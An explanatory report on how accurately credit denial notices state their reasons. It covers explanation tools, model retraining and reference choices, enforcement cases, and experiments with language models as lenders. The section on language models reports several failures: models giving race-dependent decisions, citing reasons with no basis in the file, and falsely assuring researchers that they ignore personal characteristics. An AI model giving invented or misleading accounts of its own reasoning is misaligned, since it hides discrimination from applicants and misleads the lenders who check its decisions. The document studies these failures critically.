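On the complex models, LIME did little better than chance, and improving the inputs it named raised the average predicted risk slightly. SHAP did well when it listed only harmful inputs, but much worse when it ignored the direction of the effect. In one set where it ignored direction, the model approved 24% of the neighbours. A bank that asks its vendor only whether it uses SHAP would therefore miss this setting, so it should also ask whether the software can list a factor that helped the applicant.

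On the logistic regression, SHAP did better on the test using neighbours, and LIME did better on the test that changed the inputs. Shanklin and colleagues later used an invented model to show that fidelity tests can rank explanations in opposite orders, as they did here with real credit data. A linear method such as LIME has an advantage in predicting how a nearly linear model responds to changes.

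An input that the model ignored could pass the neighbour test if it is closely correlated with one that the model used, because people who match on one measure of late payment usually match on the others too. Regulation B does not allow a lender to give such an input as a reason in a notice. The second test catches this error better, because changing an ignored input has no effect on the prediction. As a further check, the researchers changed the closest correlate of each named input instead. The inputs named by each of the four better SHAP versions had more effect than their correlates, but those named by LIME did in only 56% of cases.

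A notice can list the four largest factors accurately and still leave most of the applicant's excess risk unexplained. On the complex models, improving the four inputs that the best tool identified brought only 15% of refused applicants below the 10% line. Some applicants started far above that line, and each of the several hundred inputs has little effect on its own.

The study did not test the last step in producing a notice, which is turning model inputs into reason codes. The companies could not do this because the bureau had masked some input names, and few of them offered the service. A vendor could therefore pass both tests and still report occupation under its reason code for income. Most of the tests also had companies explain models that someone else had built, so the results don't show how accurate any vendor's reason codes are for its own scores.

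Blattner and Spiess concluded that no tool was best for every task and that a lender has to choose and test one for its own purpose. Banks seem to have reached a similar view. According to a summary of FinRegLab's 2026 framework, one step in adapting notices to machine learning is validating an explanation technique in the context where the bank uses it.

### How often the tools agreed

The researchers also counted how many of the four inputs two tools had in common for the same applicant and the same model.

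| Pairs of tools | Logistic regression | Complex models | Complex models, with similar inputs grouped |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, harmful inputs only | 2.4 of 4 | 1.8 of 4 | 2.3 of 4 |
| LIME | 1.1 of 4 | 0.3 of 4 | 1.5 of 4 |

The grouping in the last column sorted inputs into 14 categories, such as credit utilisation and severe delinquency. These categories are closer to what an applicant would see on a notice.

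Blattner and Spiess found it encouraging that grouping, together with correlations between inputs, resolved most of the disagreement among the better tools. The figures for grouping only partly support this. With 14 categories, two good tools still differed on nearly two reasons out of four. They agreed on 3.1 of 4 only when the researchers used a much coarser scheme of four loan types, such as mortgages and credit cards. But the same scheme raised agreement between LIME tools from 0.3 to 2.4, so much of the improvement comes from having so few labels. A reason that named only a loan type would also be too vague to count as specific. The evidence from correlations is somewhat better. Inputs that two good tools listed in the same position had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs.

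Disagreement alone doesn't show that either tool is wrong, since Regulation B permits more than one method. The researchers relate their result to 2022 work by Krishna and colleagues on disagreement between explanation methods in general. A bank that checks one tool against another gets only weak evidence, even if the two lists match, because both tools may share the same fault.

Applying the same tool to different models produced even less overlap. With the better SHAP versions, XGBoost and the larger neural network shared about 30% of their reasons for the same applicants, although the two models predicted default almost equally well. XGBoost and the logistic regression shared 25%. These figures suggest that if a bank built its own accurate model from bureau data and used its reasons in place of the vendor's, most of those reasons would be wrong for the vendor's model. A surrogate of the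 vendor's model might do better, but the study didn't test one.

### Whether applicants could act on the reasons

In a separate task, the companies proposed changes to get each of the 3,000 refused applicants approved within a year. They knew which inputs could change in that time and how much those inputs usually changed. The researchers then made the proposed changes in the data and ran the model again.

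| Model | Average changes proposed per applicant | Applicants then approved | Changes outside the range seen in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% | 27% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% | 32% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% | 25% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% | 43% |

Results varied widely between tools around these averages. One tool got every applicant past the logistic regression with four changes each, but about half of those changes were outside the range the researchers had seen in a year. Another got 98% of applicants past XGBoost but proposed an average of 235 changes. No one could follow advice like that, even though many of the inputs would move together in practice, as when paying down a card changes several measures of balance and utilisation at once.

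The researchers could not determine how much this matters. They did not tell the companies which inputs move together, so the results may understate the effect of a single action. The results may also overstate it, since paying off a card with a personal loan improves one input but worsens another.

For roughly a third of the applicants, the proposed changes shared no input with the reasons the same company gave for the refusal. Two companies' proposals for the same person usually had nothing in common either. This supports the view that a lender should keep advice separate from the notice. The problem that Barocas and colleagues identified by argument also appears in the output of working software.

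The experiment involved no actual applicants. It shows how models respond to altered data, but it did not test whether a person refused credit would understand "credit usage", check it against her credit report, or notice that it was wrong. The Senate committee wanted notices to achieve these things, and a tool could pass every test in the study without helping with any of them.

### Retraining the same model 100 times

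Lenders and vendors retrain their models, and this can change the reasons given for a denial even when the method and data stay the same. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, measured this on 2005 records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan. They trained 100 XGBoost models with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made during training. The models' AUCs were nearly identical, from 0.774 to 0.781.

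For each model, Lin and Wang added up the size of every input's SHAP values across all accounts and ranked the 79 inputs. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

W = 12S / [m² (n³ − n)]

Here m is the number of models and n is the number of inputs. S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's total rank across all the models and the average total. W is 1 if all the rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The computed W was 0.9775, which looks like almost perfect agreement.

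The high figure partly reflects how many inputs there were. Some were always near the top and others always near the bottom, and the large gaps between them dominate S. The inputs in the middle had much less stable ranks. One of them, a marker for carrying a card balance in August 2005, took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

A notice has room for about four reasons, so the top of the ranking matters more than W. The credit limit came first in 96 of the 100 models, and a two-month payment delay in September came second in 93. The amount of the latest payment was in the top four in only 78 models. In the other 22, a different input took its place, even though the models differed only in their seed.

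These rankings describe the whole portfolio. The study doesn't report on individuals, whose top four could be more or less stable. How the data were prepared also affected the order. Lin and Wang split repayment history into dozens of yes-or-no inputs, such as "two months late in September", but kept the credit limit as a single input. Grouping the repayment inputs might well have put payment history first.

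Lin and Wang suggest that a highly ranked but unstable variable may need further scrutiny before a lender cites it in an adverse action notice. Lenders should be careful with that advice, because the notice has to explain the model the lender used to refuse the applicant, even if another training run would have ranked the factors differently. Instability is a better argument for pinning the model version than for dropping a reason from the notice.

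### Changing the reference applicants

The choice of reference applicant can have a larger effect than the choice of model. Sudjianto and Burakov measured this in October 2026 with simulated credit files. They wrote the formula for default risk themselves, so they knew the true answer. Each of the five simulations had 300,000 applicants and six groups of inputs, such as delinquency, revolving credit and age of file. The model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants.

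Sudjianto and Burakov compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, chosen in one of two ways. The first was to draw at random from everyone just inside the approval line. The second was to pick those most similar to the applicant according to the model, which was made of decision trees. Each tree sorts people into end points called leaves, and the most similar people were those who shared a leaf with the applicant in the most trees. Sudjianto develops this second approach in two companion manuscripts from September 2026, one on comparable passing applicants and the other on neural networks that use monthly credit histories.

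Switching from the first kind of reference to the second changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula, while keeping the same reference applicants, changed it for only about 7%, and using different software to train the model changed it for 3% to 6%.

A bank would have trouble spotting such a switch in its overall figures. Delinquency was the main reason for 57% of refused applicants under the random references and 51% under the similar ones, while revolving credit rose from 26% to 33%. Many individual changes cancelled out. If a vendor changed its reference group from one month to the next, a report on how often each code appeared might show only a modest shift, even though a third of the notices would have named a different main reason under the old group.

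An accurate reason can look odd. One applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet compared with the random group, the age of her file was her second-largest disadvantage, behind delinquency. This happened because the simulated risk formula treated young files as safer when utilisation was high, and the random group had much younger files. When she was compared with the similar group, this reason disappeared. Under Regulation B, a lender that used the random group could list "length of credit history" without saying whether it was too long or too short, and she would almost certainly misread it.

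Grouping also leaves the lender to choose among the features in a group. The applicant's revolving credit group contained her balance, limit and utilisation, and the calculation gave the three a single combined share. The researchers think her file points to utilisation, but the share alone doesn't establish that.

The paper's main subject is conditional weight of evidence, which measures what a factor adds to the lender's knowledge of risk. Traditional weight of evidence looks at how common a category is among defaulters relative to everyone else, so 85% utilisation gets the same value in every file. The conditional version depends on the rest of the applicant's file. For factor j it is:

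Wⱼ = log-odds of default given the whole file − log-odds of default given the file without factor j

Suppose people with the same payment history and other details as an applicant have a 10% risk of default, and learning her revolving credit details raises her estimated risk to 20%. Her odds of default rise from 1:9 to 1:4, a factor of 2.25. The natural logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81, so the revolving credit details provide 0.81 units of evidence.

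The researchers tried two ways of estimating this. Both involved training a second model without the factor, either on actual defaults or to reproduce the original model's predicted risks. Reproducing the predicted risks was more accurate for all six groups, with typical errors of 0.09 to 0.18 units, compared with 0.15 to 0.21 for training on defaults. But it depends on the original model being accurate, as it was in the simulation.

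Sudjianto and Burakov state that conditional evidence is not an adverse action reason. When two factors carry the same information, each adds nothing once the other is known, so both get a value of zero even if the model relied on them heavily. In the simulation, the values for the six groups added up to only about half of the total evidence for the average refused applicant. A lender that ranked reasons by these values could leave out factors that contributed heavily to the refusal.

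They also applied the method to 9,443 real home equity loan files released by FICO. The data contained no real refusals, so they set an approval line themselves. Each time they split the data, only 45 to 76 people fell just inside the line, and they drew 30 reference applicants from that group. A small bank that wanted to draw such references from its own customers might also have few people to choose from. The 32% figure comes only from the simulations and could be higher or lower on real files.

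### Models that need no separate explanation

Some researchers think lenders should avoid these problems by using models that people can read directly. Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for this in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which Lin and Wang cite. Rudin argues that a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be the model itself. She also argues that complex models often predict no better than well-built simple ones on structured data with meaningful inputs, such as credit files.

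Her first point applies most directly to LIME and surrogate models, which imitate the original model. Shapley values instead divide the gap between two of the model's actual outputs, and the calculation can be exact. The lender still has to choose the reference applicant and the groups of inputs, as it does for a points scorecard. In the FinRegLab study, even the better SHAP tools agreed on only 2.4 of 4 reasons for the logistic regression, whose weights anyone with the model could read.

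The evidence on accuracy is mixed. XGBoost's AUC of 0.871 is well above the logistic regression's 0.820, but the researchers chose the regression's 44 inputs automatically and did little to refine it. The companies' own models make a fairer comparison. One used only 20 inputs and was designed to be easy to interpret. The published results do not show which model was which, but the weakest of the six company models scored 0.844, so this one was at most 0.027 below XGBoost's 0.871. The same limit applies to an XGBoost model that one company had constrained to respond to most inputs in a single direction. In the simulation by Nair and colleagues, a similar constraint did not reduce accuracy.

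Small differences in accuracy can affect many people. FinRegLab's earlier research found that machine learning raised approvals by as much as 4% compared with traditional models in simulations, which at 2023 levels would mean about two million more credit card accounts. The figure doesn't show what a lender would lose by choosing an interpretable machine learning model over an opaque one.

Banks differ in how they keep their models understandable, according to FinRegLab's 2026 framework. Some rely mainly on limiting the model's structure and inputs, while others combine such limits with post-hoc explanations. FinRegLab warns that models sold as "inherently interpretable" can still involve complex mathematics and need careful validation. It also notes that lenders with traditional models often add separate credit rules to make up for what the model can't capture. A simple model with many such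 rules may be harder to explain as a whole than it looks, although the lender at least knows its own rules.

If a vendor keeps its model secret and gives the bank only a score, a scorecard with 20 inputs is as opaque to the bank as a neural network. An interpretable model does reduce how much the vendor has to disclose, because the points for each factor are enough to explain a scorecard's result. A model with hundreds of interacting inputs may have no such points.

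### Which of these tests a bank could run

The researchers in these experiments could run their models as often as they liked, but whether a bank can do the same depends on its contract. To improve the named inputs and rescore the applicant, the bank must be able to edit the inputs and query the model. Comparing one refused applicant with 50 reference applicants across six groups of inputs takes 64 runs for each reference applicant, or 3,200 in all. Finding people who fall in the same leaves as the refused applicant requires access to the model's trees, and retraining the model requires the training data.

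A bank could run the neighbour test without any of this, using its own records of past applications, as long as it kept the input values, scores and reason codes, and knew which inputs each code covered. Suppose the codes for the woman refused a car loan stand for payment history and utilisation. The bank would find past applicants with nearly the same history and utilisation and count how many reached the pass mark of 120. It would repeat this for all its refusals, and then again with factors picked at random.

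If the vendor's codes did no better than the random factors, the bank would have good grounds to demand an explanation, even without querying the model. A good result would be less informative, because a small bank may have few close matches, particularly when a notice lists four reasons, and codes based on the wrong one of two correlated factors would still pass. To find out whether the model had used an applicant's income or her occupation, the bank would have to change one of them and see whether the score changed.

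## Experiments on language models that decide or explain

Changing one input to see whether the result changes also works on language models. Researchers have edited a line or two of a loan application, such as the applicant's race or neighbourhood, and recorded how the model's recommendation changed. Unlike a scoring model, a language model will also write reasons for its answer when asked, so researchers can compare those reasons with the edits that changed its recommendation.

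### Three jobs for a language model

A lender could give a language model any of three jobs, and what makes a stated reason true depends on the job.

| Job | What a truthful principal reason refers to | How the notice can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on the application | The parts of the application that moved the model's decision | The model writes a plausible reason that had no effect |
| Turning another model's reason codes into prose | The factors that lowered the score in the other model | The prose adds, drops or reverses a factor |
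| Extracting inputs from documents or bank transactions for a conventional score | The extracted inputs that lowered the score | The score used a figure or label that was wrong |

For all three, Regulation B requires the lender to state factors it actually considered and omit no principal reason. The regulators' 2026 guidance on models excludes generative AI, but Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address its risks.

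Using a language model to extract data from documents changes the rest of the process least. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that 38% of mortgage lenders used AI in 2024, and that 63% of those relied on outside products for work such as classifying documents, underwriting and risk scoring. Suppose a language model reads the payslips of the woman in the car loan case and records her monthly income as $2,500 instead of $5,200. The scoring model lowers her score because of the recorded income, and the vendor's method correctly identifies income as the main reason. The notice then names the right factor, even though the income scored was wrong. She may not realise this, because the lender has to name the factor but not the amount.

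Bank transactions are harder because the language model has to interpret them. If it labels an applicant's monthly transfer to her sister as a loan repayment, the notice might give existing debts as a reason for the denial, and she would search her records for a debt that doesn't exist. The bank can look for such errors without seeing inside either model by having staff compare a sample of the original documents with the extracted values.

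### Changing a line of a mortgage application

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, April 2024) describes an early experiment on lending decisions by language models. The researchers took 1,000 real mortgage applications from data that lenders report under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act (HMDA). They made six versions of each, describing the applicant as Black or white and giving a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They then asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

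The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical files, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, the approval gap was 13.3 points. Bowen and colleagues saw similar patterns across eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Gaps also appeared when they replaced the line about race with a name or city that suggested race.

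Before the experiment, Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications. It replied that its responses "do not take into account any personal characteristics of individuals". A bank that relied on this assurance instead of testing the model would have been badly misled. They did not expect lenders to underwrite mortgages with an off-the-shelf model, and they didn't ask the model to explain each decision.

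Agarwal and colleagues did ask models for reasons, in November 2026. They used 8,373 applications that real lenders had denied in 2023, all from neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They gave each application to four small open models twice, once as recorded and once with the details of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. The two versions differed only in the neighbourhood's minority share and its relative income, which they matched to within 10%. The applicant's income, debts, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio stayed the same. Each model had to approve or deny the loan and choose from nine standard reasons for any denial.

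Three of the four models denied the original applications clearly more often than the same applications with a white neighbourhood. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. The table gives each model's average gap in percentage points and what happened when the researchers added an instruction.

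| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

In the 2024 experiment, telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest rate gap to 0.14 points. Agarwal and colleagues later got less encouraging results, but they used very different models. They also sent their instructions in a format that most of those models had not been trained on, which may have weakened the effect. A bank would have to test such an instruction on the model it uses before relying on it.

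### Reasons with nothing behind them

The reasons in the 2026 experiment were often unfounded. Llama-Open-Finance-8B, a version of Llama adapted for finance, regularly cited credit history, although the applications contained none. Among applications from majority-Black neighbourhoods in Georgia that the model denied both in their original form and with a white neighbourhood substituted, it cited credit history for 52.6% of the originals and 45.9% of the altered versions. Agarwal and colleagues emphasise the difference between these figures, but both are alarming for an adverse action notice because the model had no credit history to consider.

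Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral for 39.7% of the originals from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 25.4% of the altered versions, although the loan-to-value ratio was identical. The neighbourhood caused the difference, but a notice that gave "collateral" as the reason would conceal this and defeat its main purpose, which is to deter discrimination.

Mistral-7B had almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons, which a bank that compared only approval rates would have missed. For the same group in New York, it chose "other" as the reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the altered versions.

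These were small models working from thin files, without credit scores or savings. A larger model with a full application might invent fewer reasons.

Asking a model how it uses its inputs also gives unreliable answers. In *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025) had four small open models estimate the chance that borrowers would repay. They asked the models whether each of 12 numerical inputs would have a positive, negative or neutral effect, then used SHAP to measure the direction of each input's effect on a sample of 250 loans.

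| Model | Answers that matched the measured direction, out of 12 | Matches when the model also had to explain its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 7 |

Random answers would match about four times. The researchers suspect that the models guessed from the names of the inputs rather than describing how they used them. The questions were about each input in general, so the results don't show how well a model would explain one applicant's refusal. The models were also weak at the task, with AUCs from 0.59 to 0.67 on the loan data.

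Measuring the effects directly is more dependable but takes more work. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), a related study of LendingClub loans, needed about 440 runs of the language model per applicant to estimate SHAP values for 21 inputs. A bank with query access could probably run that many queries for each applicant it refuses. It would then have to put the measured factors in the notice and ignore the model's own explanation.

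Other research suggests that the problem extends to larger models and to tasks other than credit. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's step-by-step explanation can leave out something in the prompt that changed its answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* found similar omissions in models trained to reason at length before answering. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A lender that plans to take its reasons for a denial from the model's written reasoning may therefore have less to use as models improve, and what remains may be incomplete.

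### Ten runs of one application

A language model may also give a different decision or different reasons when a bank submits the same application again. For each word or part of a word in the response, the model calculates the probability of every possible option, and the software usually picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable option. Two runs can still differ, because servers may round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and this can change which of two almost equally probable options comes out ahead.

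Bowen and colleagues set the temperature to zero in most of their experiments. Occasionally a reply came back in the wrong format, and they resent the same request until they got a usable one. This works only if replies vary even at temperature zero. Some vendors don't let the user set the temperature, and a vendor that hasn't pinned the version may change the model between runs.

Suppose the bank in the car loan case replaced its vendor's score with a language model and ran the woman's application ten times, asking for two reasons with each refusal.

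| Run | Decision | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refuse | History, utilisation |
| 2 | Refuse | Utilisation, history |
| 3 | Approve | |
| 4 | Refuse | History, inquiries |
| 5 | Refuse | History, utilisation |
| 6 | Approve | |
| 7 | Refuse | Income, utilisation |
| 8 | Refuse | History, utilisation |
| 9 | Approve | |
| 10 | Refuse | History, inquiries |

In practice the bank would probably run the application once. If it got run 7, the notice would list income and utilisation, although every other refusal lists history. The bank couldn't fix this by printing the most common reasons, because those come from runs that didn't decide her application. Any of the seven lists could also be wrong about what influenced the model's decision.

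Chance is also part of the reason for a denial when the model's output varies between runs. If each run has a 70% chance of refusing an applicant, two runs will disagree 42% of the time. A notice that lists only factors from her file omits the fact that the same file might have passed on another run. Chang (2026), in *AI Trust Gaps Challenge Mortgage Rep and Warrant Model*, warns mortgage lenders that varying outputs and layers of vendors can leave them unable to reconstruct why they denied someone.

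The bank could instead decide by majority over ten runs and treat the number of refusals as a score. To test whether the applicant's payment history was a reason for the refusal, it would substitute a typical approved applicant's history and run the application ten more times. If refusals fell from seven to two, her history probably mattered. If changing her inquiries lowered the count from seven to six, the bank would learn almost nothing, because the count typically varies by one or two by chance. Detecting small effects would take far more runs, and repeating each step of the SHAP calculation ten times would increase the number of runs from 440 to 4,400.

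A lender can avoid most of this variation by running a fixed model on its own computers at zero temperature. Agarwal and colleagues used this setup, and their models still gave credit history as a reason when the file contained none. Repeatable output helps a bank reconstruct a refusal, but it doesn't ensure that the stated reasons are true.

### Prose written from reason codes

A language model that only explains another model's score doesn't have to explain its own behaviour, but it needs the reasons for that score. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on LendingClub loans with 24 inputs, then calculated which inputs mattered most for each of 500 borrowers.

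When the researchers gave the language models the ranked inputs and asked for them back, the models made one mistake in 3,000 lists. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed "delinquencies in past 2 years" to "2 months". On a notice, that error could lead someone to look for a missed payment in the wrong period.

The language models did much worse when they saw the borrower's data and the predicted risk but not the ranking. The table shows how many of the true top four inputs they named on average, first with no examples and then with two worked examples. Picking four inputs at random would get 0.67 right on average.

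| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | XGBoost, no examples | XGBoost, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

A bank that receives only a score therefore can't replace the missing reason codes by asking a language model to infer them from the application. Newer language models may infer them more accurately, but their answers would still be guesses because they have no access to the vendor's model.

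Geng and colleagues asked for lists, and errors seem more common in free prose. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) examined one paragraph about a 34-year-old who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. Their scoring model estimated the risk of default at 94%. They gave a small language model the four strongest factors and the direction of each, along with the applicant's whole profile.

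| Factor | Measured effect on predicted risk | What the paragraph stated |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raised it, by far the most | Nothing |
| Renting a home | Raised it | Raised it |
| Venture purpose | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Income | Lowered it | Raised it |
| Age | Lowered it slightly | Raised it |

Age wasn't among the four factors supplied, so the language model must have taken it from the profile. Age had slightly helped the applicant, but a notice based on this paragraph would say it had counted against them, which matters because ECOA bans age discrimination in US lending.

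One bad paragraph from a model with 2.7 billion parameters doesn't establish a failure rate. In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) measured failure rates for larger open models, though their tests covered incomes, images, film reviews, diamonds and wine rather than credit. Human checkers found errors in 22% of explanations from the best model and 41% from the worst. Many of these explanations had to cover more factors than a denial notice would, which gave the models more chances to make errors.

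A second language model also checked the explanations. The best checker blocked 182 of 209 faulty ones, according to the results table. (The paper's text gives 164, but 182 fits the reported accuracy of 95.2%.) The worst blocked only nine of the 209.

A checker also has to look for missing reasons. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) had 20 language models explain denials under fixed rules for public benefits and computer access. In one case, a family was ineligible for public housing because its assets were too high and because it owned a suitable home. A model mentioned only the assets, so a family that brought them under the limit would be denied again. A bank with several automatic refusal rules could make the same mistake and omit a principal reason from its notice.

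Arunkumar V counted an explanation as adequate if changing the facts it named could reverse the denial. When more than one reason applied, the commercial models gave adequate explanations in 92% to 99% of cases and the smaller open models in 23% to 70%. Asking for every rule that caused the denial improved the results of all the models that had scored poorly. One of the best open models dropped from 97% to 58% without access to the rules.

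Three language models then judged the explanations. Asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave high marks to between 84% and 89% of the explanations and barely distinguished the adequate ones from the rest. The best judge separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, when asked whether fixing the named facts would work. A vendor that uses one language model to check another should therefore be able to tell the bank exactly what it asks the checker.

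### Confining the model to verified codes

Defenders of language models could argue that a lender would avoid most of these problems by letting the model only reword reason codes that someone has already verified. The near-perfect copying in the LendingClub experiment supports this. The paragraph about the venture loan is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the language model received the applicant's whole profile, and a bank could supply only the codes.

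Pratama and Tseng propose three automatic checks, which test whether every factor in the text was in the list supplied, whether each has the right direction, and whether the strongest one is included. They calculate that these checks would have blocked their faulty paragraph. For a notice, the bank should also require every listed reason to appear. If the text fails, the software can print a standard phrase instead. None of this requires access to the scoring model, but the software has to recognise which factor each sentence refers to, which is easier with fixed phrases than with free prose.

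These restrictions leave the language model little to do. A lookup table can turn a code into "length of residence" without dropping or inventing anything. Mermigkis and colleagues found that their best model lowered the reading level from postgraduate to roughly the end of high school, but they compared its prose with the raw output of explanation software, which no lender would send to an applicant. Longer text also gives the model more room to add a direction or a cause that Regulation B doesn't require and that may be false.

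If the vendor has filed an input under the wrong code, the notice will be false even if a language model rewords that code perfectly. To verify the code, the bank needs the same access to the scoring model whether a language model or a lookup table writes the final sentence.

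## Findings from examinations, enforcement and surveys of lenders

Examiners can check whether a lender has verified its reason codes by asking to see the tests. The CFPB looked into this at auto lenders and reported its findings in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a special January edition on advanced technologies. The lenders had never validated the accuracy of their method for choosing reasons.

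### Car lenders with untested reasons

The car lenders used machine-learning scoring models, some with more than 1,000 inputs. Examiners concluded that the lenders had not done enough to make their notices comply with the law, including in how they selected reasons when a model's score led to the refusal. The examiners told the lenders to test and validate their methods for identifying principal reasons.

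The lenders updated their procedures and sent reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing when the Bureau published. The Bureau did not describe the tests. A description would have been useful because nobody can try every combination of 1,000 inputs, so the lenders must have chosen which ones to test.

The examiners objected that nobody had checked whether the reasons given to applicants were accurate. The Bureau did not report that any applicant received a false reason, and the lenders' notices may have been accurate. The objection relied partly on the 2022 circular, which has since been withdrawn, so an examiner giving the same instruction today would have less official support.

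Readers also can't tell how common the problem was. The edition covers "select examinations", and the Bureau protects lenders' anonymity by writing about them in the plural even when a finding concerns only one. The Bureau doesn't say who built the models. A lender that had bought its model would have needed the vendor's help to carry out the instruction, or at least the right to query the model.

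Examiners of car lenders also found that the lenders had no process for adequately reviewing inputs for discrimination risks before putting them in a model. The lenders kept an input if their analysis found that it contributed at all to accuracy, and they didn't have to assess how much. Many of the inputs were types of data that lenders have not traditionally used for scoring. The Bureau's concern was discrimination, but a lender that hasn't looked closely at its inputs will also have trouble describing them accurately in a notice.

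At credit card lenders, the examiners used open-source software that reduces bias to build alternative versions of the models, keeping the same machine learning algorithm and lending strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found a version that appeared to narrow racial disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. Building such versions takes far more access than most of a vendor's customers have. With that access, the examiners could also have recalculated the reasons for a sample of refusals and compared them with the notices the lenders sent, but the edition reports no such comparison.

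### A menu without the right reasons

A Massachusetts settlement gives more detail about how a notice can go wrong inside a lender. In July 2025, Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances private student loans, agreed to pay the state $2.5 million. The *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sets out the allegations and terms. Much of what the state alleged about the notices concerned a drop-down menu, although the office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), emphasises the company's use of AI.

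Earnest's employees could refuse applicants themselves, and picked one to three reasons from a fixed list when they did. Various versions of the list left out some educational factors, although Earnest's models scored applicants partly on their type of degree, the rank of their school and the rate at which borrowers from that school defaulted. If the right reason was missing, the employee allegedly chose another.

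Earnest also used a model to generate denial reasons automatically, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had denied the application, without any insight into that model's decision.

These faults would have needed quite different amounts of information to fix.

| Alleged fault | What could have prevented it | Information about the model that this requires |
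|---|---|---|
| The menu lacked some scored factors | A menu that covers every input | A list of the inputs |
| Employees chose another reason when the right one was missing | A box for writing in the reason | None, if the employee already knows the reason |
| The software gave no specific reason and an employee had to find one | A breakdown of that applicant's score | Each factor's contribution, or enough queries to calculate it |

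Earnest designed and trained its own models, so no vendor was withholding information from it. Its first refinancing model was a scorecard with variables and weights chosen by people, and until September 2017 it included a separate subscore for the school's default rate. Someone at the company could have read that subscore for any applicant. A lender can therefore have complete access to a simple model and still send the wrong reasons if the information doesn't reach the person or software that fills in the notice.

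The settlement requires Earnest to adopt methods for three things:

- ensuring that it uses interpretable models for underwriting;
- confirming the accuracy of every system that produces reasons, in a way that lets someone validate each reason on each individual notice;
- ensuring that notices state the principal reasons specifically and accurately.

The second requirement is stricter than anything in the CFPB's circulars, because a good average result on a sample of refusals would not satisfy it. The first is harder to apply because the agreement does not define "interpretable". Earnest and the state could disagree, for example, about whether a large set of decision trees qualifies if each input can push the score in only one direction.

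Earnest must also keep an inventory of all the underwriting models it uses or develops, with the training algorithm, the training and test data, the parameters and the dates of use. Because the inventory covers models Earnest uses as well as those it develops, Earnest apparently could not complete it for a vendor's model if the vendor withheld the parameters or training data. The settlement therefore comes close to requiring Earnest to get the fullest access a vendor could give. Regulation B has no similar requirement for other lenders.

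For each application, Earnest must keep the inputs, the model's prediction and how it used that prediction. It must also document its algorithmic decisions and keep the documentation for four years. These records would allow someone to rerun an old application. The list of data to keep does not include the reason codes or the reference applicants, which Earnest would also need to check an old notice properly.

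Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid litigation, so no court tested the evidence, and the agreement doesn't include the number of applicants who received a wrong reason. The $2.5 million also covers claims of discrimination, including the automatic refusal of applicants who were neither citizens nor green card holders, so it doesn't show what inaccurate notices alone would cost. The state acted under its own consumer protection law and treated breaches of ECOA's notice duty as unfair and deceptive practices. Other states with similar laws could do the same while federal agencies do less.

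Employees can also give false reasons for a denial when no model is involved. Asurity's *Accuracy of Adverse Action Notices* (2023), a compliance company's blog post, describes a November 2023 consent order in which the CFPB alleged that a major bank had failed to give applicants accurate reasons. The bank was Citibank, whose employees had allegedly rejected credit card applicants because they had Armenian surnames and then given them other reasons. Access to a scoring model would not have exposed this, because employees made the decisions.

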